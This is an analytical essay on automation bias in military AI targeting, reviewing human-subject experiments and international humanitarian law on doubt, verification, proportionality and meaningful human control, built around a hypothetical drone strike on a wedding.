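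According to Shereshevsky's summary of the results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if the strike would harm many civilians. The difference disappeared when the researchers supplied more detailed information. They found no evidence of automation bias, although Shereshevsky cautions that this is one study with clear limitations.

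This is algorithm aversion in the second sense, trusting a machine less than a human source. The experiment compared two sources of a recommendation, and someone can trust software less than an intelligence officer and still defer to both. The result therefore isn't evidence that participants would stand by their own reading of a scene. None of them first decided that a gathering was a wedding and then learned that the software disagreed.

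A lower approval rate also doesn't show that people decided badly, since caution would be right if the software's targets were less reliable than the officers'. The study is still strong evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically prefer a computer's recommendation, and it has by far the largest military sample of the four.

This seems to conflict with the reported twenty-second approvals of Lavender's targets. Both could be accurate, since an officer with little faith in the software may still approve a name in twenty seconds because the unit expects it. Kahn and colleagues argue that if an organisation's standing procedures instruct people to trust an algorithm more than it deserves, the fault lies with the organisation and not with operator bias.

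### Shoot or hold fire

Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, used film instead of still pictures. In August and September 2024, 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy each watched twelve clips of about twenty seconds. They played a gunner 500 metres away who was covering colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. A stranger appeared, and the trainee could move a crosshair and click to shoot. Their orders were to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

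In one series of clips the stranger carried either a rifle or a camera, and in the other either a gun or a phone. Some clips had boxes and labels like those of object-recognition software, and the labels were sometimes wrong. Whether the labels were present or accurate made no statistically significant difference to whether the trainees decided correctly.

Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees trusted their own eyes. They also mention a simpler explanation, that the researchers had warned everyone the labels could be wrong.

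The trainees' own visual judgment was not always reliable, however. In the first series, their accuracy depended heavily on what the stranger carried. The paper reports its results as coefficients, which can be converted into probabilities if they come from a standard logit model, as is usual for this kind of experiment. With the clearer footage, the baseline is 0.84, a rifle adds 1.72 and a camera subtracts 1.72. The predicted chance of a correct decision is then 1 / (1 + e⁻²·⁵⁶) ≈ 93 per cent for a rifle and 1 / (1 + e⁰·⁸⁸) ≈ 29 per cent for a camera, so the trainees would have shot most of the people carrying cameras. A correct label could have improved many of the decisions in those clips, but the experiment detected no benefit. In the second series, the same calculation gives a more than 90 per cent chance of a correct decision for both the gun and the phone.

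"No significant difference" doesn't rule out a modest effect, because the analysis splits 972 decisions (81 people watching twelve clips each) into four groups. The labels also named objects rather than identifying the stranger as a terrorist, which would have challenged the trainees' judgment much more directly.

### Why the results conflict

Of the four experiments, only those by Holbrook's and Kahn's teams tested whether people changed their first answer after it was contradicted. The Israeli experiments measured willingness to approve a strike, and the Australian one measured how well people decided when labels were on the screen from the start.

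| Experiment | Participants | What they could examine | What they knew about the machine | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | Students, online adults | A picture whose mark had gone | It called itself fallible | Most gave in when contradicted |
| Kahn and colleagues | Cadets, young civilians | Visible features of an aircraft | Well tested, or still in testing | Most kept their answer |
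| *Black Box Warfare* | Israeli military personnel | Information from software or officers | More or less detail | Fewer approvals on the software's word |
| Dobos and colleagues | Australian trainee officers | Moving film | Labels could be wrong | No significant effect |

The clarity of the evidence probably explains most of the gap between the first two studies. Holbrook's team chose pictures that would leave people unsure, and participants' confidence averaged only about 55 per cent before the robot answered. Kahn's figures come from rounds in which the aircraft's shape gave the answer. Horowitz and Kahn's nine-country study fits this explanation, since people changed their answers more often in the harder rounds and less often if they had done well in practice.

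The choice of participants must also matter, but perhaps less than it seems. The young civilians in Kahn's comparison had no military training, yet they kept their answers far more often than Holbrook's participants did.

What people heard about reliability doesn't fully explain the results. The Australian trainees heard a warning and apparently ignored the labels, while Holbrook's participants heard a warning from the robot itself and still followed the robot. A warning may work only when people have something better to rely on, as the trainees did with the film in front of them.

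The stakes also differed. A wrong answer about an aircraft harmed no one, even in the imagined scenario. Holbrook's participants had seen pictures of children, and the Israeli personnel were most cautious about the software when a strike would harm many civilians. In the Australian clips, a mistake in either direction could kill someone, because the stranger might be about to shoot a colleague. That may be why so many trainees fired at a person holding a camera.

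### What this would mean over the valley

Suppose the operator saw women and children enter the side building an hour before the label appeared. Nobody has come out since, and the recording is hard to search. The operator then has a fading memory to set against a definite answer, much as in Holbrook's experiment, and could well give in. If cloth is still fluttering on a car bonnet in the middle of the picture, the situation is more like Kahn's, and a trained operator would probably hold firm.

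The Israeli results are more relevant to the commander, who depends on what others report. A commander who hears only that software has labelled the gathering as terrorist may hesitate, particularly with forty people in the courtyard. A report that lists fourteen vehicles, twelve rifles and a suspect's phone could remove that hesitation, even though all of these may be found at a wedding. The experiment showed that detail makes people more willing to approve a strike based on the software's assessment, but this doesn't establish that they approve the right strikes.

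If the Australian finding holds, an operator who sees a wedding will ignore the label, and the guests will be safe. But an operator who sees rifles and takes the guests for fighters would also ignore a "civilian" label and could kill them, much as the trainees got no measurable help from correct "camera" labels. Holbrook's results are more hopeful in this second case, because people gave up the answer "enemy" more readily than the answer "civilian".

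An operator can also move partway. Love and colleagues had 89 people estimate how much of a display was orange and how much blue, see a machine's estimate, and then revise their own. Researchers measure the revision with a number called the weight of advice:

weight = (second estimate − first estimate) / (machine's estimate − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the machine, and a weight of 1 means they adopted its answer. Earlier studies, mostly with human advisers, typically found an average weight of about 0.3. In Love's experiment, most participants' behaviour best fitted simple averaging, however far the machine's estimate was from their own.

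Suppose the operator puts the chance that the gathering is hostile at 20 per cent and reads the screen's 95 per cent as a probability. If the operator gives the software's figure a weight of 0.3, their estimate rises to 20 + 0.3 × 75 = 42.5 per cent. With a weight of 0.5 it rises to 57.5 per cent, and the operator now considers the wedding "probably hostile" without having decided to trust the software over their own eyes. Adjusting towards an adviser's estimate is reasonable when the adviser is well calibrated, but in a valley where few gatherings are hostile, a score of 95 per cent may correspond to a real chance of only 16 per cent.

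### What nobody has tested

No experiment has shown an operator a gathering and asked what it was for. Participants identified marks, aircraft and objects in a stranger's hand. A better view could settle what each of these was, but it may not settle the purpose of a wedding attended by armed men.

The experiments were also short. Kahn's survey took a median of twelve minutes, and the Australian trainees watched about four minutes of film. A drone crew may watch one compound for hours. Nobody has measured whether an operator near the end of a long shift is more likely to accept a label they disagree with, or to stop looking and commit an error of omission.

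Holbrook's study also leaves out rank, since its robot was a partner with no authority over anyone. On a real mission, a commander may have already accepted the label before it reaches the operator. An operator who insists that the gathering is a wedding would then be contradicting a superior as well as a machine.

The largest gap in the evidence is how operators treat software that has been right for months. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn's team, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. If the same is true of targeting, operators will become less likely to catch the software's remaining mistakes as it improves.

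How much an operator trusts the software after months of use also depends on which labels they see confirmed. In the invented valley, more than 99.9 per cent of the software's "civilian" labels are right, but most of its "hostile" labels are wrong. An operator who had seen correct "civilian" labels on hundreds of quiet afternoons would trust the "hostile" labels too much.

Prison officials in Catalonia routinely use a system called RisCanvi to predict which inmates will reoffend. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports that officials depart from its assessment only 3.2 per cent of the time, though only about 18 per cent of the inmates it classes as high-risk go on to reoffend. The officials' high rate of agreement may reflect automation bias, but they would also agree with nearly all the assessments if most were "low risk" and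 correct. The agreement rate doesn't show how often they overrule a wrong "high risk" assessment, which is the figure needed to tell whether they hold to their own judgment.

No one has tested whether operators hold to their own judgment in real strikes, for obvious reasons. But an armed force could learn a good deal from its own records if it logged what the operator thought before the label appeared and later established who the people were.

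### Training and explanations

Bad training contributed to the two Patriot accidents of 2003. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that the Army made automatic engagement the default and drilled crews by rote, until operators trusted the system without question. In some of that year's incidents, the battery was in a semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong identification.

The brief contrasts this with the Navy, which trained its Aegis crews to rely on human judgment, and presents the Vincennes as an example of that approach failing. The training did differ, but both the brief and Kahn's 2026 paper repeat the mistaken claim that Aegis had identified the airliner the ship shot down as civilian.

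Good training might therefore help, and the West Point results are consistent with that, but a little training may not be enough. In the nine-country study, the predicted chance that someone changed their answer on an algorithm's advice was 20 per cent for people with the least AI background, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people with slight knowledge overestimate how well they understand the technology. The study compared different people at one point in time and didn't train anyone, so it can't show that a half-day course would make operators more credulous. Its results are still a reason for an armed force to test its operators with wrong labels after the course.

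Explanations are the usual remedy in interface design. In the Israeli experiments, they reduced aversion to the software, which helps when the software is right. Kahn's team cites research suggesting that explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. For the wedding, a useful explanation would have to include evidence against the label, such as the children in the side building, as well as the rifles that support it.

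### Answering before the label appears

The remedy with the best experimental support is to make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function because it forces people to think the case through instead of checking whether the machine's answer sounds plausible.

In the first of two experiments by Agudo and colleagues, 150 people in Spain read witness statements in three criminal cases and judged whether the defendant was guilty. A supposed AI system gave the right assessment twice and then a wrong one. The wrong assessment impaired people's judgment more if they saw it before giving their own verdict. The paper also describes two earlier studies with similar results. In one, people predicted whether defendants would miss their court date or be arrested again before trial. In the other, they picked the ingredient with the most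 carbohydrate in a meal.

Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested the drawbacks as well as the benefits of deciding before seeing an AI's recommendation. Yan assigned 240 trainee teachers in China to three groups. One group recorded a decision about a classroom problem before seeing an AI recommendation, another saw the recommendation first, and the third worked without AI. Half of the recommendations were misleading.

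When the advice was misleading, people who had decided first had 1.9 times the odds of a right answer, and their odds of copying the advice completely were 60 per cent lower. When the advice was good, they did slightly worse than the other group, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, with a range of uncertainty from 40 per cent lower odds of a right answer to 13 per cent higher. Deciding first may therefore make people appreciably less accurate when the machine is right, and Yan acknowledges that the study wasn't designed to rule this out.

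Recording an answer first is not enough to make people keep it. All of Holbrook's participants did so, and most abandoned their answer when the robot disagreed. They could check it only against their memory of a mark they had seen for two-thirds of a second. The trainee teachers had chosen a reason along with their decision, so they could compare the recommendation with that reason. An operator should probably also record what they see (children, cloth on a car, no lookout) as well as the word "wedding", and note the time of each observation so that they can find it again in the video.

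Holbrook and colleagues suggest another version, in which the machine gives its answer only when the person asks for it. That would be difficult with a drone whose software also searches for targets. If an alert sent the camera to the compound, the operator already knows that the software found something suspicious there, even with the label hidden. A second operator who hasn't seen the alert could look at the same video, perhaps mixed in with footage of ordinary gatherings so that the request doesn't reveal the software's suspicion. None of these experiments tested that with a drone crew.

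## What the law requires when identity is in doubt

The strike must be lawful whether or not the operator accepts the drone's label, and the word "terrorist" does not make it lawful. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, has no such category of target. Being on a terrorist watch list does not by itself make someone a lawful target, while an army may bomb a sleeping enemy soldier who has never committed terrorism.

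### Whom an attacker may target

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) lists in its online casebook the people an attacker may target directly: combatants, fighters, and civilians directly participating in hostilities.

Combatants are members of a state's armed forces, apart from medical staff and chaplains. The men in the valley don't belong to a state's armed forces. Maddocks, writing on the US military's legal manual, explains that membership of an armed group has no formal basis in domestic law and that members may wear no uniform and live among civilians. States therefore have to judge membership in other ways, such as by what a person does for the group.

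The ICRC's 2009 guidance on direct participation in hostilities uses the term "continuous combat function" for a lasting role in an armed group that involves taking part in the fighting, including planning or directing attacks. People with such a role count as fighters, and an attacker may target them at any time. Someone who only recruits or raises money for the group remains a civilian. So does a farmer who occasionally joins an attack, but he loses his protection while he is taking a direct part in hostilities. Under the guidance, an act counts as direct participation if it meets three conditions: it is likely to cause military harm or to kill or injure protected people, it causes that harm directly, and its purpose is to help one side against the other.

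| Guest in the courtyard | Status under the ICRC guidance |
|---|---|
| A commander who plans the group's attacks | Lawful target, even while eating |
| The group's fundraiser | Civilian |
| A farmer who planted one roadside bomb last month and went home | Civilian again |
| A cousin who brings his rifle to celebrations | Civilian |
| A man wanted for an old embassy bombing who has left the group | Civilian, whom police may arrest |

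The United States treats a wider range of people as lawful targets. Its Law of War Manual generally treats membership of an armed group as enough, whatever the member's job, so the fundraiser might be a lawful target. It also counts civilians as direct participants if they "effectively and substantially contribute" to an enemy's ability to fight. Critics in Congress called that reading a "global outlier", according to *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024), a note in the *American Journal of International Law*.

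These rules apply only in an armed conflict. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that fighting between a government and an armed group qualifies only if the violence is prolonged and the group has some organisation. If the violence in the valley falls short of that, human rights law applies without the law of armed conflict. It is much stricter, allowing police to kill intentionally only when that is strictly unavoidable to protect life. The commander's rank would not justify killing him unless he was also about to kill someone and could not be arrested in time.

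Human rights law can also bind a state abroad when it has effective control over territory or persons, as the Irish Centre for Human Rights' *Education under attack during conflict* (2026) notes. Lawyers disagree about whether a drone overhead counts as such control.

### The rules in Additional Protocol I

The fullest written rules are in *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Several of them bear directly on the courtyard:

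- **Doubt (Article 50).** A person whose status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian".
- **Verification (Article 57).** Those who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military one.
- **Cancellation (Article 57).** The attacker must cancel or suspend the attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target isn't military, or that the attack would be disproportionate.
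- **Proportionality (Articles 51 and 57).** An attack is unlawful if the civilian harm it may be expected to cause would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

The compound itself has some protection, because Article 52 requires an attacker who is unsure whether fighters are using a house to presume that they aren't. Under Article 50, a civilian population keeps its civilian character even if some fighters are present.

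William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, stresses in *A Commentary on the Amendments* (2023) that an attacker must apply these rules in order, first establishing that the target is lawful and only then weighing the harm to civilians. A mistake in the first step distorts the second. If the commander accepts "terrorist gathering" as a description of all forty people, the commander will expect no civilian deaths, and almost any strike will look proportionate.

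### States that never joined, and wars the treaty doesn't cover

About 175 states are parties to the Protocol, but the United States, Israel, Iran, India, Pakistan and Turkey are not. They are bound by customary law, the rules that states generally follow because they accept them as obligatory.

Customary law matters even to states that joined the Protocol, because the Protocol mainly covers wars between states. A government fighting an armed group is in a non-international conflict. The separate treaty for those conflicts, Additional Protocol II, protects civilians from attack but has no rule on doubt and no list of precautions. France is a party to both treaties but still needed customary law for those rules at Bounti.

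A customary rule can exist alongside an identical treaty rule, but Pocar points out that the written version usually adds detail that custom may lack, so each rule has to be considered separately. The duty to verify is well established as custom, as Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons learned from the Minab school strike* says. The ICRC's 2005 study of customary law lists the duty to cancel and the ban on disproportionate attacks as custom in both international and non-international armed conflicts.

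The rule on doubt is less secure. Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, law professors at West Point, argue in *The Civilian Presumption Misnomer* (2023) that its customary status is "unsettled". They note that even the ICRC study omits it from the numbered rules and mentions it favorably only in the commentary. Boothby thinks that at least the rule about houses and other civilian objects is customary law. The United States has accepted the same wording in a treaty on mines and booby traps.

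### How much doubt is enough

Some doubt will nearly always remain about a gathering filmed from several kilometres up. If any doubt were enough to trigger Article 50, drones could hardly ever lawfully attack people who wear no uniform, and no state reads the article that way.

Nasu and Watts trace the wording to the conference that drafted the treaty, where delegates replaced "presumed" with "considered", partly because several wanted a rule that an ordinary soldier could understand. On this reading, the rule applies only when the evidence is mixed, and soldiers must act honestly on the information they have and not guess. Britain declared that it would apply the rule only where "substantial doubt" remained. Norway's military manual calls for weighing the degree of doubt against the importance of the attack.

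The ICRC is more protective. Under its 2009 guidance, an attacker who is still in doubt after all feasible checks must presume that the person is protected. The attacker needs only as much certainty as the circumstances reasonably allow, not the certainty required in a criminal trial. The commentary in the 2005 study is looser. It calls for a careful assessment of whether there are sufficient indications to justify an attack, but an attacker still can't fire at someone just for looking dubious.

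The Yugoslavia tribunal applied the rule to Stanislav Galić, the Bosnian Serb general whose forces besieged Sarajevo. In its 2003 judgment it held that nobody may attack a person when it isn't reasonable, given the information available, to believe that the person is a combatant. It listed clothing, activity, age and sex among the factors to consider. Since this was a criminal trial, the prosecution had to prove that a reasonable person could not have held that belief. A soldier acquitted by such a court may still have broken the rule on doubt. Rona (2026) points out in *The Iranian School Strike* that not every violation of the law of armed conflict is a war crime.

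The American position has changed the most. In its 2015 manual, the Pentagon said that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status. It argued that such a presumption might demand more certainty than war allows and could encourage fighters to hide among civilians. The Pentagon reversed this position in July 2023. Under the revised manual, commanders "must presume" that people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. A commander needs an "honest and genuine belief" that the target is military, and speculation is not enough. For example, a commander may not target a man if all that is known about him is that he is of military age.

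The 2023 text still allows decision-makers to attack "even if they have some doubt", provided they act in good faith and take feasible precautions. It sets no standard of proof. What is reasonable depends on the time available, the risk to civilians, the risk to friendly forces and the military advantage expected. Lawfare was still quoting this wording in 2026.

| Authority | When the attacker must hold fire |
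|---|---|
| Article 50 | In case of doubt, with no amount given |
| Britain | When substantial doubt remains |
| ICRC guidance | When doubt remains after every feasible check |
| Galić judgment | When it isn't reasonable to believe the person is a combatant |
| US manual, 2015 | When the case for attack is only hypothetical or speculative |
| US manual, 2023 | Unless information assessed in good faith indicates a lawful target |

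Military lawyers disliked the revision for different reasons. Nasu and Watts think it goes further than the treaty because it tells soldiers to presume everyone is a civilian even when nothing has raised a doubt. Charles Dunlap argues in *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) that the revision could endanger civilians and warfighters alike. Brian Cox, in *Practical Concerns Related to the Presumption of Civilian Status* (2023), objects that doubt "almost always exists in targeting operations" and that a legal adviser can't tell a commander how much certainty would overcome the presumption.

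Cox has a point, but a percentage would not help much when nobody knows the base rate. Nasu and Watts's objection matters less over the valley than it might on a front line, because a crew that knows nothing about forty people in a courtyard is already in doubt about them. Boothby prefers a test from another military lawyer, Michael Schmitt, which is whether the attacker is "confident enough in the circumstances". That fits the view most of these authorities share, that less confidence may be acceptable for soldiers under fire than for a crew that can wait until evening.

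A manual's effect also depends on the people who apply it. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) reports that Pete Hegseth replaced the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force and abolished teams whose job was to limit harm to civilians.

### When the operator objects

Under the US manual, an operator who makes the final decision and sincerely thinks the gathering is a wedding may not attack it, because they don't honestly believe it is a military target. The drone's label changes this only if it changes the operator's mind.

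More often a commander decides. The operator's sincerity then has no automatic legal effect, but the objection is information, and Boothby argues that a decision-maker has to consider all relevant information that is reasonably available before choosing what to rely on. "Women and children went into the side building at ten past two" is a mixed indication of the kind that triggers the rule on doubt. The commander may be able to remove the doubt, for example if analysts replay the video and find that only grown men went in. If the doubt remains, the strike should not go ahead. An operator who can say only that the scene feels wrong gives the commander less to go on, but it is plainly feasible for the commander to take a few seconds to ask why.

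The drone's label alone is a weak reason to dismiss the operator's objection, because in a valley like the hypothetical one, the label is right only about one time in six.

It is harder to say who has broken the law when the objection never reaches the commander. In Uruzgan in 2010, analysts identified some people as children, but the helicopter crews were told they were military-aged males. Age and sex alone would not meet the test in today's US manual, but the crews were also told of at least three weapons and may have honestly believed that the targets were fighters. Article 57, however, covers everyone who plans or decides on an attack. If an armed force's reporting chain omits the analysts' mention of children, the force has arguably not done everything feasible to verify the target.

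### When the software sees civilians

In the reverse case, the operator and the commander are sure they see fighters, but the software labels the gathering civilian. The rule on doubt has no exception for doubts raised by a machine. If the software is known to be reliable in places like this one, its label counts against attacking, and ignoring it would be hard to defend as reasonable. The attacker should at least find out what the label is based on.

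A "civilian" label may also be very weak evidence, because some software might display it whenever it fails to find a weapon. A label based on a stretcher or a red cross deserves far more weight.

The law also makes some allowance for a crew short of time, like that of the Vincennes, who misread their own data in the few minutes before an attack they thought was coming. It makes much less for a drone crew that nobody is shooting at.

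An armed force could avoid awkward doubts by never installing software that detects civilians, or by hiding its results from the crew. Whether that would be lawful depends on which precautions count as "feasible". If the software is already on the drone and works, switching off the civilian labels looks like a failure to take a precaution that requires almost no effort or money.

### Whether the attacker must keep watching

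Feasible precautions are those that are practicable or practically possible, taking into account humanitarian and military considerations. Lawfare describes the American standard as diligence, which does not require an attacker to do everything possible. The US manual's examples of precautions include checking how reliable the information is, consulting lists of sites that must not be attacked, reviewing old targets in light of new information, and using surveillance to gather more information.

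A drone that can circle over seated men for another three hours can usually gather more information, so further observation is feasible unless the commander can give a good reason to hurry. France's public account of the Bounti strike did not explain why the strike could not wait.

More hours of the same video may add nothing, as the Kabul strike showed. The duty is to verify, so the attacker may need to get information another way, such as by calling someone who knows the village or asking an analyst who hasn't heard the tip about a commander. The US manual treats measures against cognitive bias, such as training and "red teams" that challenge a conclusion, as good policy that the law doesn't require. Boothby replies that reducing a bias is part of the legal duty if an armed force knows that the bias leads to wrong identifications and knows how to reduce it. On that reasoning, an armed force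 that has read the experiments on automation bias might be obliged to have operators record what they see before the label appears.

Verification can also go out of date. According to Rona, the Revolutionary Guard's navy had stopped using the Iranian school building in Minab some years before the United States bombed it. Just Security's analysis of the strike emphasises that an attacker has to assess a building's status in the circumstances at the time. So a compound where fighters met last month isn't a military target today merely because it is still in the database.

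If the commander still has serious doubt after every feasible check, the people in the courtyard count as civilians and the commander must not attack them.

### When the mistake comes to light late

If the commander approves the strike and the operator then sees a bride, the attacker must cancel. Article 57 doesn't restrict this duty to commanders, but Britain has declared that the duty extends only to people with the authority and the practical possibility to stop the attack. On that reading, it would not cover an analyst who can only type into a chat or an operator whose missile is one second from impact.

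The wording leaves some uncertainty about weaker evidence, because the duty to cancel applies when an error "becomes apparent", which sounds like more than doubt. An attacker might argue that after approval, suspecting a wedding is no longer enough to stop the strike. That argument is weak before the missile is released, because nobody has attacked yet, the rule on doubt still applies, and waiting does as little harm as it did a minute earlier. After release, with only seconds left to act, the higher threshold makes more sense.

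Failing to notice the mistake does not always violate the law. The Air Force inspector general found no violation in the Kabul strike, although the video had shown a child.

### A known commander at a real wedding

The operator and the software could both be right if the gathering is a wedding and one of the guests plans the armed group's attacks. He has a continuous combat function, so he remains a lawful target even at the wedding. The other guests remain civilians, so the gathering as a whole is not a lawful target.

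The attacker first has to be sure that the intended target is present, and a phone he once used is poor evidence. A valuable target can tempt a commander to accept less certainty, and the Norwegian and American military manuals both allow the importance of an attack to affect how much doubt is tolerable. But the target's importance is not evidence about anyone else at the gathering.

Article 57 also requires the attacker to take precautions, including choosing means and methods that avoid or at least minimize civilian deaths. Suppose a missile fired now would kill the target and about twelve guests, while one fired at his car on an empty road tonight would kill him and perhaps a driver. If waiting is feasible, the attacker has to wait, even if twelve deaths were arguably not excessive. The attacker may also have a less destructive weapon. The United States has used a version of the Hellfire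 missile that carries blades instead of an explosive charge.

The decision depends on proportionality only if no such alternative exists. The law doesn't specify how many civilian deaths a given military advantage can justify. Under the Galić judgment, the test is whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected excessive civilian casualties. Armed forces sometimes set numbers in advance. Yuval Abraham's sources on Lavender said that the Israeli army had allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior member of an armed group, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. The army replied that it assesses each strike individually. A fixed allowance is hard to reconcile with the treaty, because the advantage of killing a junior fighter varies from day to day and may be close to nothing.

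The Galić judges considered an attack very similar to a strike on the wedding. On 1 June 1993 two shells hit a football tournament in Dobrinja, a suburb of Sarajevo, where off-duty soldiers were among about 200 spectators. The judges wrote that even if the gunners had known about the soldiers and aimed at them, firing on such a crowd, with many children in it, would have been unlawful. By that reasoning, the presence of real fighters, even a significant number of them, doesn't make the crowd a lawful target. The case doesn't rule out every strike on a guest, because a drone's missile is far more accurate than a mortar.

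A commander might attend the wedding because he expects the guests to protect him. Article 51 forbids him to use civilians as a shield. Under the same article, his violation doesn't release the attacker from its duties, so the attacker must still count the guests in full when weighing the expected harm.

### When no person makes the judgment

These rules assume that someone forms a belief, has doubts and notices mistakes. When a drone without a link to an operator reaches the courtyard, nobody can do these things.

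Boothby thinks the existing rules are adequate. In his provisional view, the duty of good faith applies to the people who buy, test, install, activate and monitor an autonomous weapon, as well as to those who command its use. The US manual likewise places legal obligations on people, not weapons. On this approach, an officer who sends an autonomous drone into the valley must honestly believe, on adequate evidence, that whatever it attacks there will be a lawful target. If the drone can't tell a wedding from a meeting of fighters, and weddings take place in the valley, sending it there is unlawful even without a new treaty.

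Others think the judgment has to happen at the time of the attack. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab revisited* (2026) argues that nobody can delegate verification to an algorithm and that a person must remain accountable "at the point of approval". The Diplomatic Insight's *How 'Epic Fury' Exposed International Humanitarian Law's Fatal Gap* adds that lawyers have always interpreted "feasible" according to how long a human commander needs to decide, and that no existing framework explains what the word means when the chance to intervene lasts seconds. Laurent Gisel of the ICRC holds part of each view. He told Gault that humanitarian law covers the weapons "of yesterday, those of today, and those of tomorrow", but he wants states to prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict others.

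The duty to cancel an attack is the hardest for Boothby's approach to meet. An officer can set a rule before launch that the drone attacks only above a score of 0.95, but the same score is more reliable in some valleys than in others, and if the bride appears ten minutes later, the mistake can't become apparent to anyone because no one is watching. Software could abort the attack when it detects signs of civilians, but only signs that someone thought of beforehand. That may be good enough for an incoming missile over open sea, where there are few civilians, but probably not for forty people whose purpose is unclear.

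Both sides could therefore agree that sending such a drone into the valley would be unlawful, but they would still disagree about whether the present rules are clear enough to stop anyone. To show a violation, an investigator would have to know what the officer believed, how the software performed in testing and what the drone's sensors recorded. But France did not give the UN even the intelligence behind a strike that people had ordered. A ban on attacking people without a human decision would bind only the states that accepted it, but investigators could sometimes check compliance by examining the wreckage, as they did when they found drones without antennas in Zaporizhzhia.

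## Human control and responsibility

A person who presses a button without looking at the courtyard still satisfies a rule that a human must decide on every attack. Many campaigners and diplomats therefore ask for a stronger requirement, usually called meaningful human control. Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase in 2013. In a 2016 briefing paper for the group, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes argued that it is unacceptable for a machine to apply force without human control, and that a person who simply presses "fire" when a computer prompts them is not in control. Most later definitions agree on these points but differ on what the person has to know, how much time they need, and whether they have to be present at the moment of attack.

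### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, proposed two conditions for such control, adapted from an older theory of when people are morally responsible for what they do.

"Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems" (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out a condition called tracking, which requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. The system can include the crew and their procedures as well as the drone. A rough test is to change one fact and see whether the outcome changes, for example whether the drone would hold fire if the people in the courtyard were wedding guests instead of fighters.

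The other condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what may result, and that others may rightly hold them responsible. It is enough if the person was in a position to understand these things. The usual example is a drunk driver who can't brake in time but is still responsible because they chose to drink while sober enough to foresee the drive home.

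Neither condition requires anyone to be at the controls during the attack, and having someone there doesn't guarantee that either condition holds.

An operator who approves each strike within seconds and checks only that the target is male, as officers described for Lavender, would act the same way if the fighters were replaced with male wedding guests. Tracking therefore fails on the most important difference, and the guests are no safer than they would be without an operator. Tracing may still succeed, because an operator who knows that one name in ten is wrong understands fairly well what approving the whole list will do, as does the superior who told them to hurry.

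A power to veto strikes satisfies the tracking condition only if the operator has enough time and a clear enough picture to use it. With half an hour and clear video, the operator sees the bride and stops the strike. With three seconds, the outcome depends on the software alone. It would then be unfair to trace responsibility for the deaths to the operator, who had no chance to understand the scene. Responsibility more plausibly traces to whoever set the three-second limit, if that person knew how long people need to understand such a scene.

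A commander who sets an area and a target profile in advance can in principle satisfy both conditions without further contact with the weapon. Very little besides a missile approaches a warship at missile speed over open sea, so an automatic gun that fires at such objects does what the captain has reason to want. A profile such as "armed men converging in vehicles" is less reliable in a valley where wedding guests carry rifles, because it can also fit the guests.

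Whether the deaths trace to this commander depends on what the commander could have known. Perhaps an engineer knew that the training data contained no weddings but had never heard of the valley, while the commander knew about the weddings there but had been told only that the software was right 95 per cent of the time. Together they had the necessary knowledge, but neither had all of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven might reply that the commander could have asked about the training data. That reply is fair if asking would have produced the information, but much less so if the manufacturer treated the data as a trade secret.

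Tracking also raises the question of whose reasons count. The drone that exploded in Zaporizhzhia was apparently looking for propane tanks because its makers wanted it to. The definition refers to relevant moral reasons, which presumably excludes theirs, but then people who disagree about whom an army may kill will also disagree about whether a weapon is under control. For example, the American manual and the Red Cross guidance differ on whether an army may kill the armed group's fundraiser.

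### Appropriate levels of human judgment

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. American policy avoids the phrase "meaningful human control". The directive does not define "appropriate". According to a 2016 American statement to the UN, cited by Just Security, the vagueness is deliberate because the right level depends on where and how the weapon operates.

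Other clauses are more concrete. The weapon must finish its attack within a time and an area that fit the commander's intentions, and otherwise stop or request operator input. The interface must show the system's status and which actions are the operator's and which are the machine's. Trained operators need clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Tests must be realistic and include an enemy who adapts. An armed force that did all this well would come closer to meeting both philosophical conditions, since testers could discover that the software doesn't distinguish weddings from meetings, and operators could learn this in training.

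The strictest requirement is a review by senior Pentagon officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. It covers autonomous weapons but exempts semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. A drone that would attack the gathering unless the operator vetoed the strike would need the review, but the same drone would be exempt if it waited for the operator's approval, even if the operator gave it in two seconds. Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles are also exempt, but only when used against objects rather than people.

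Software that just labels the gathering may fall outside the directive, which covers only weapon systems. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the Pentagon should extend its definition of autonomous weapons to any software that can select and engage targets without an operator, including software that commands other weapons. The extended definition would still exclude software that recommends a strike and gives the operator two seconds to approve it.

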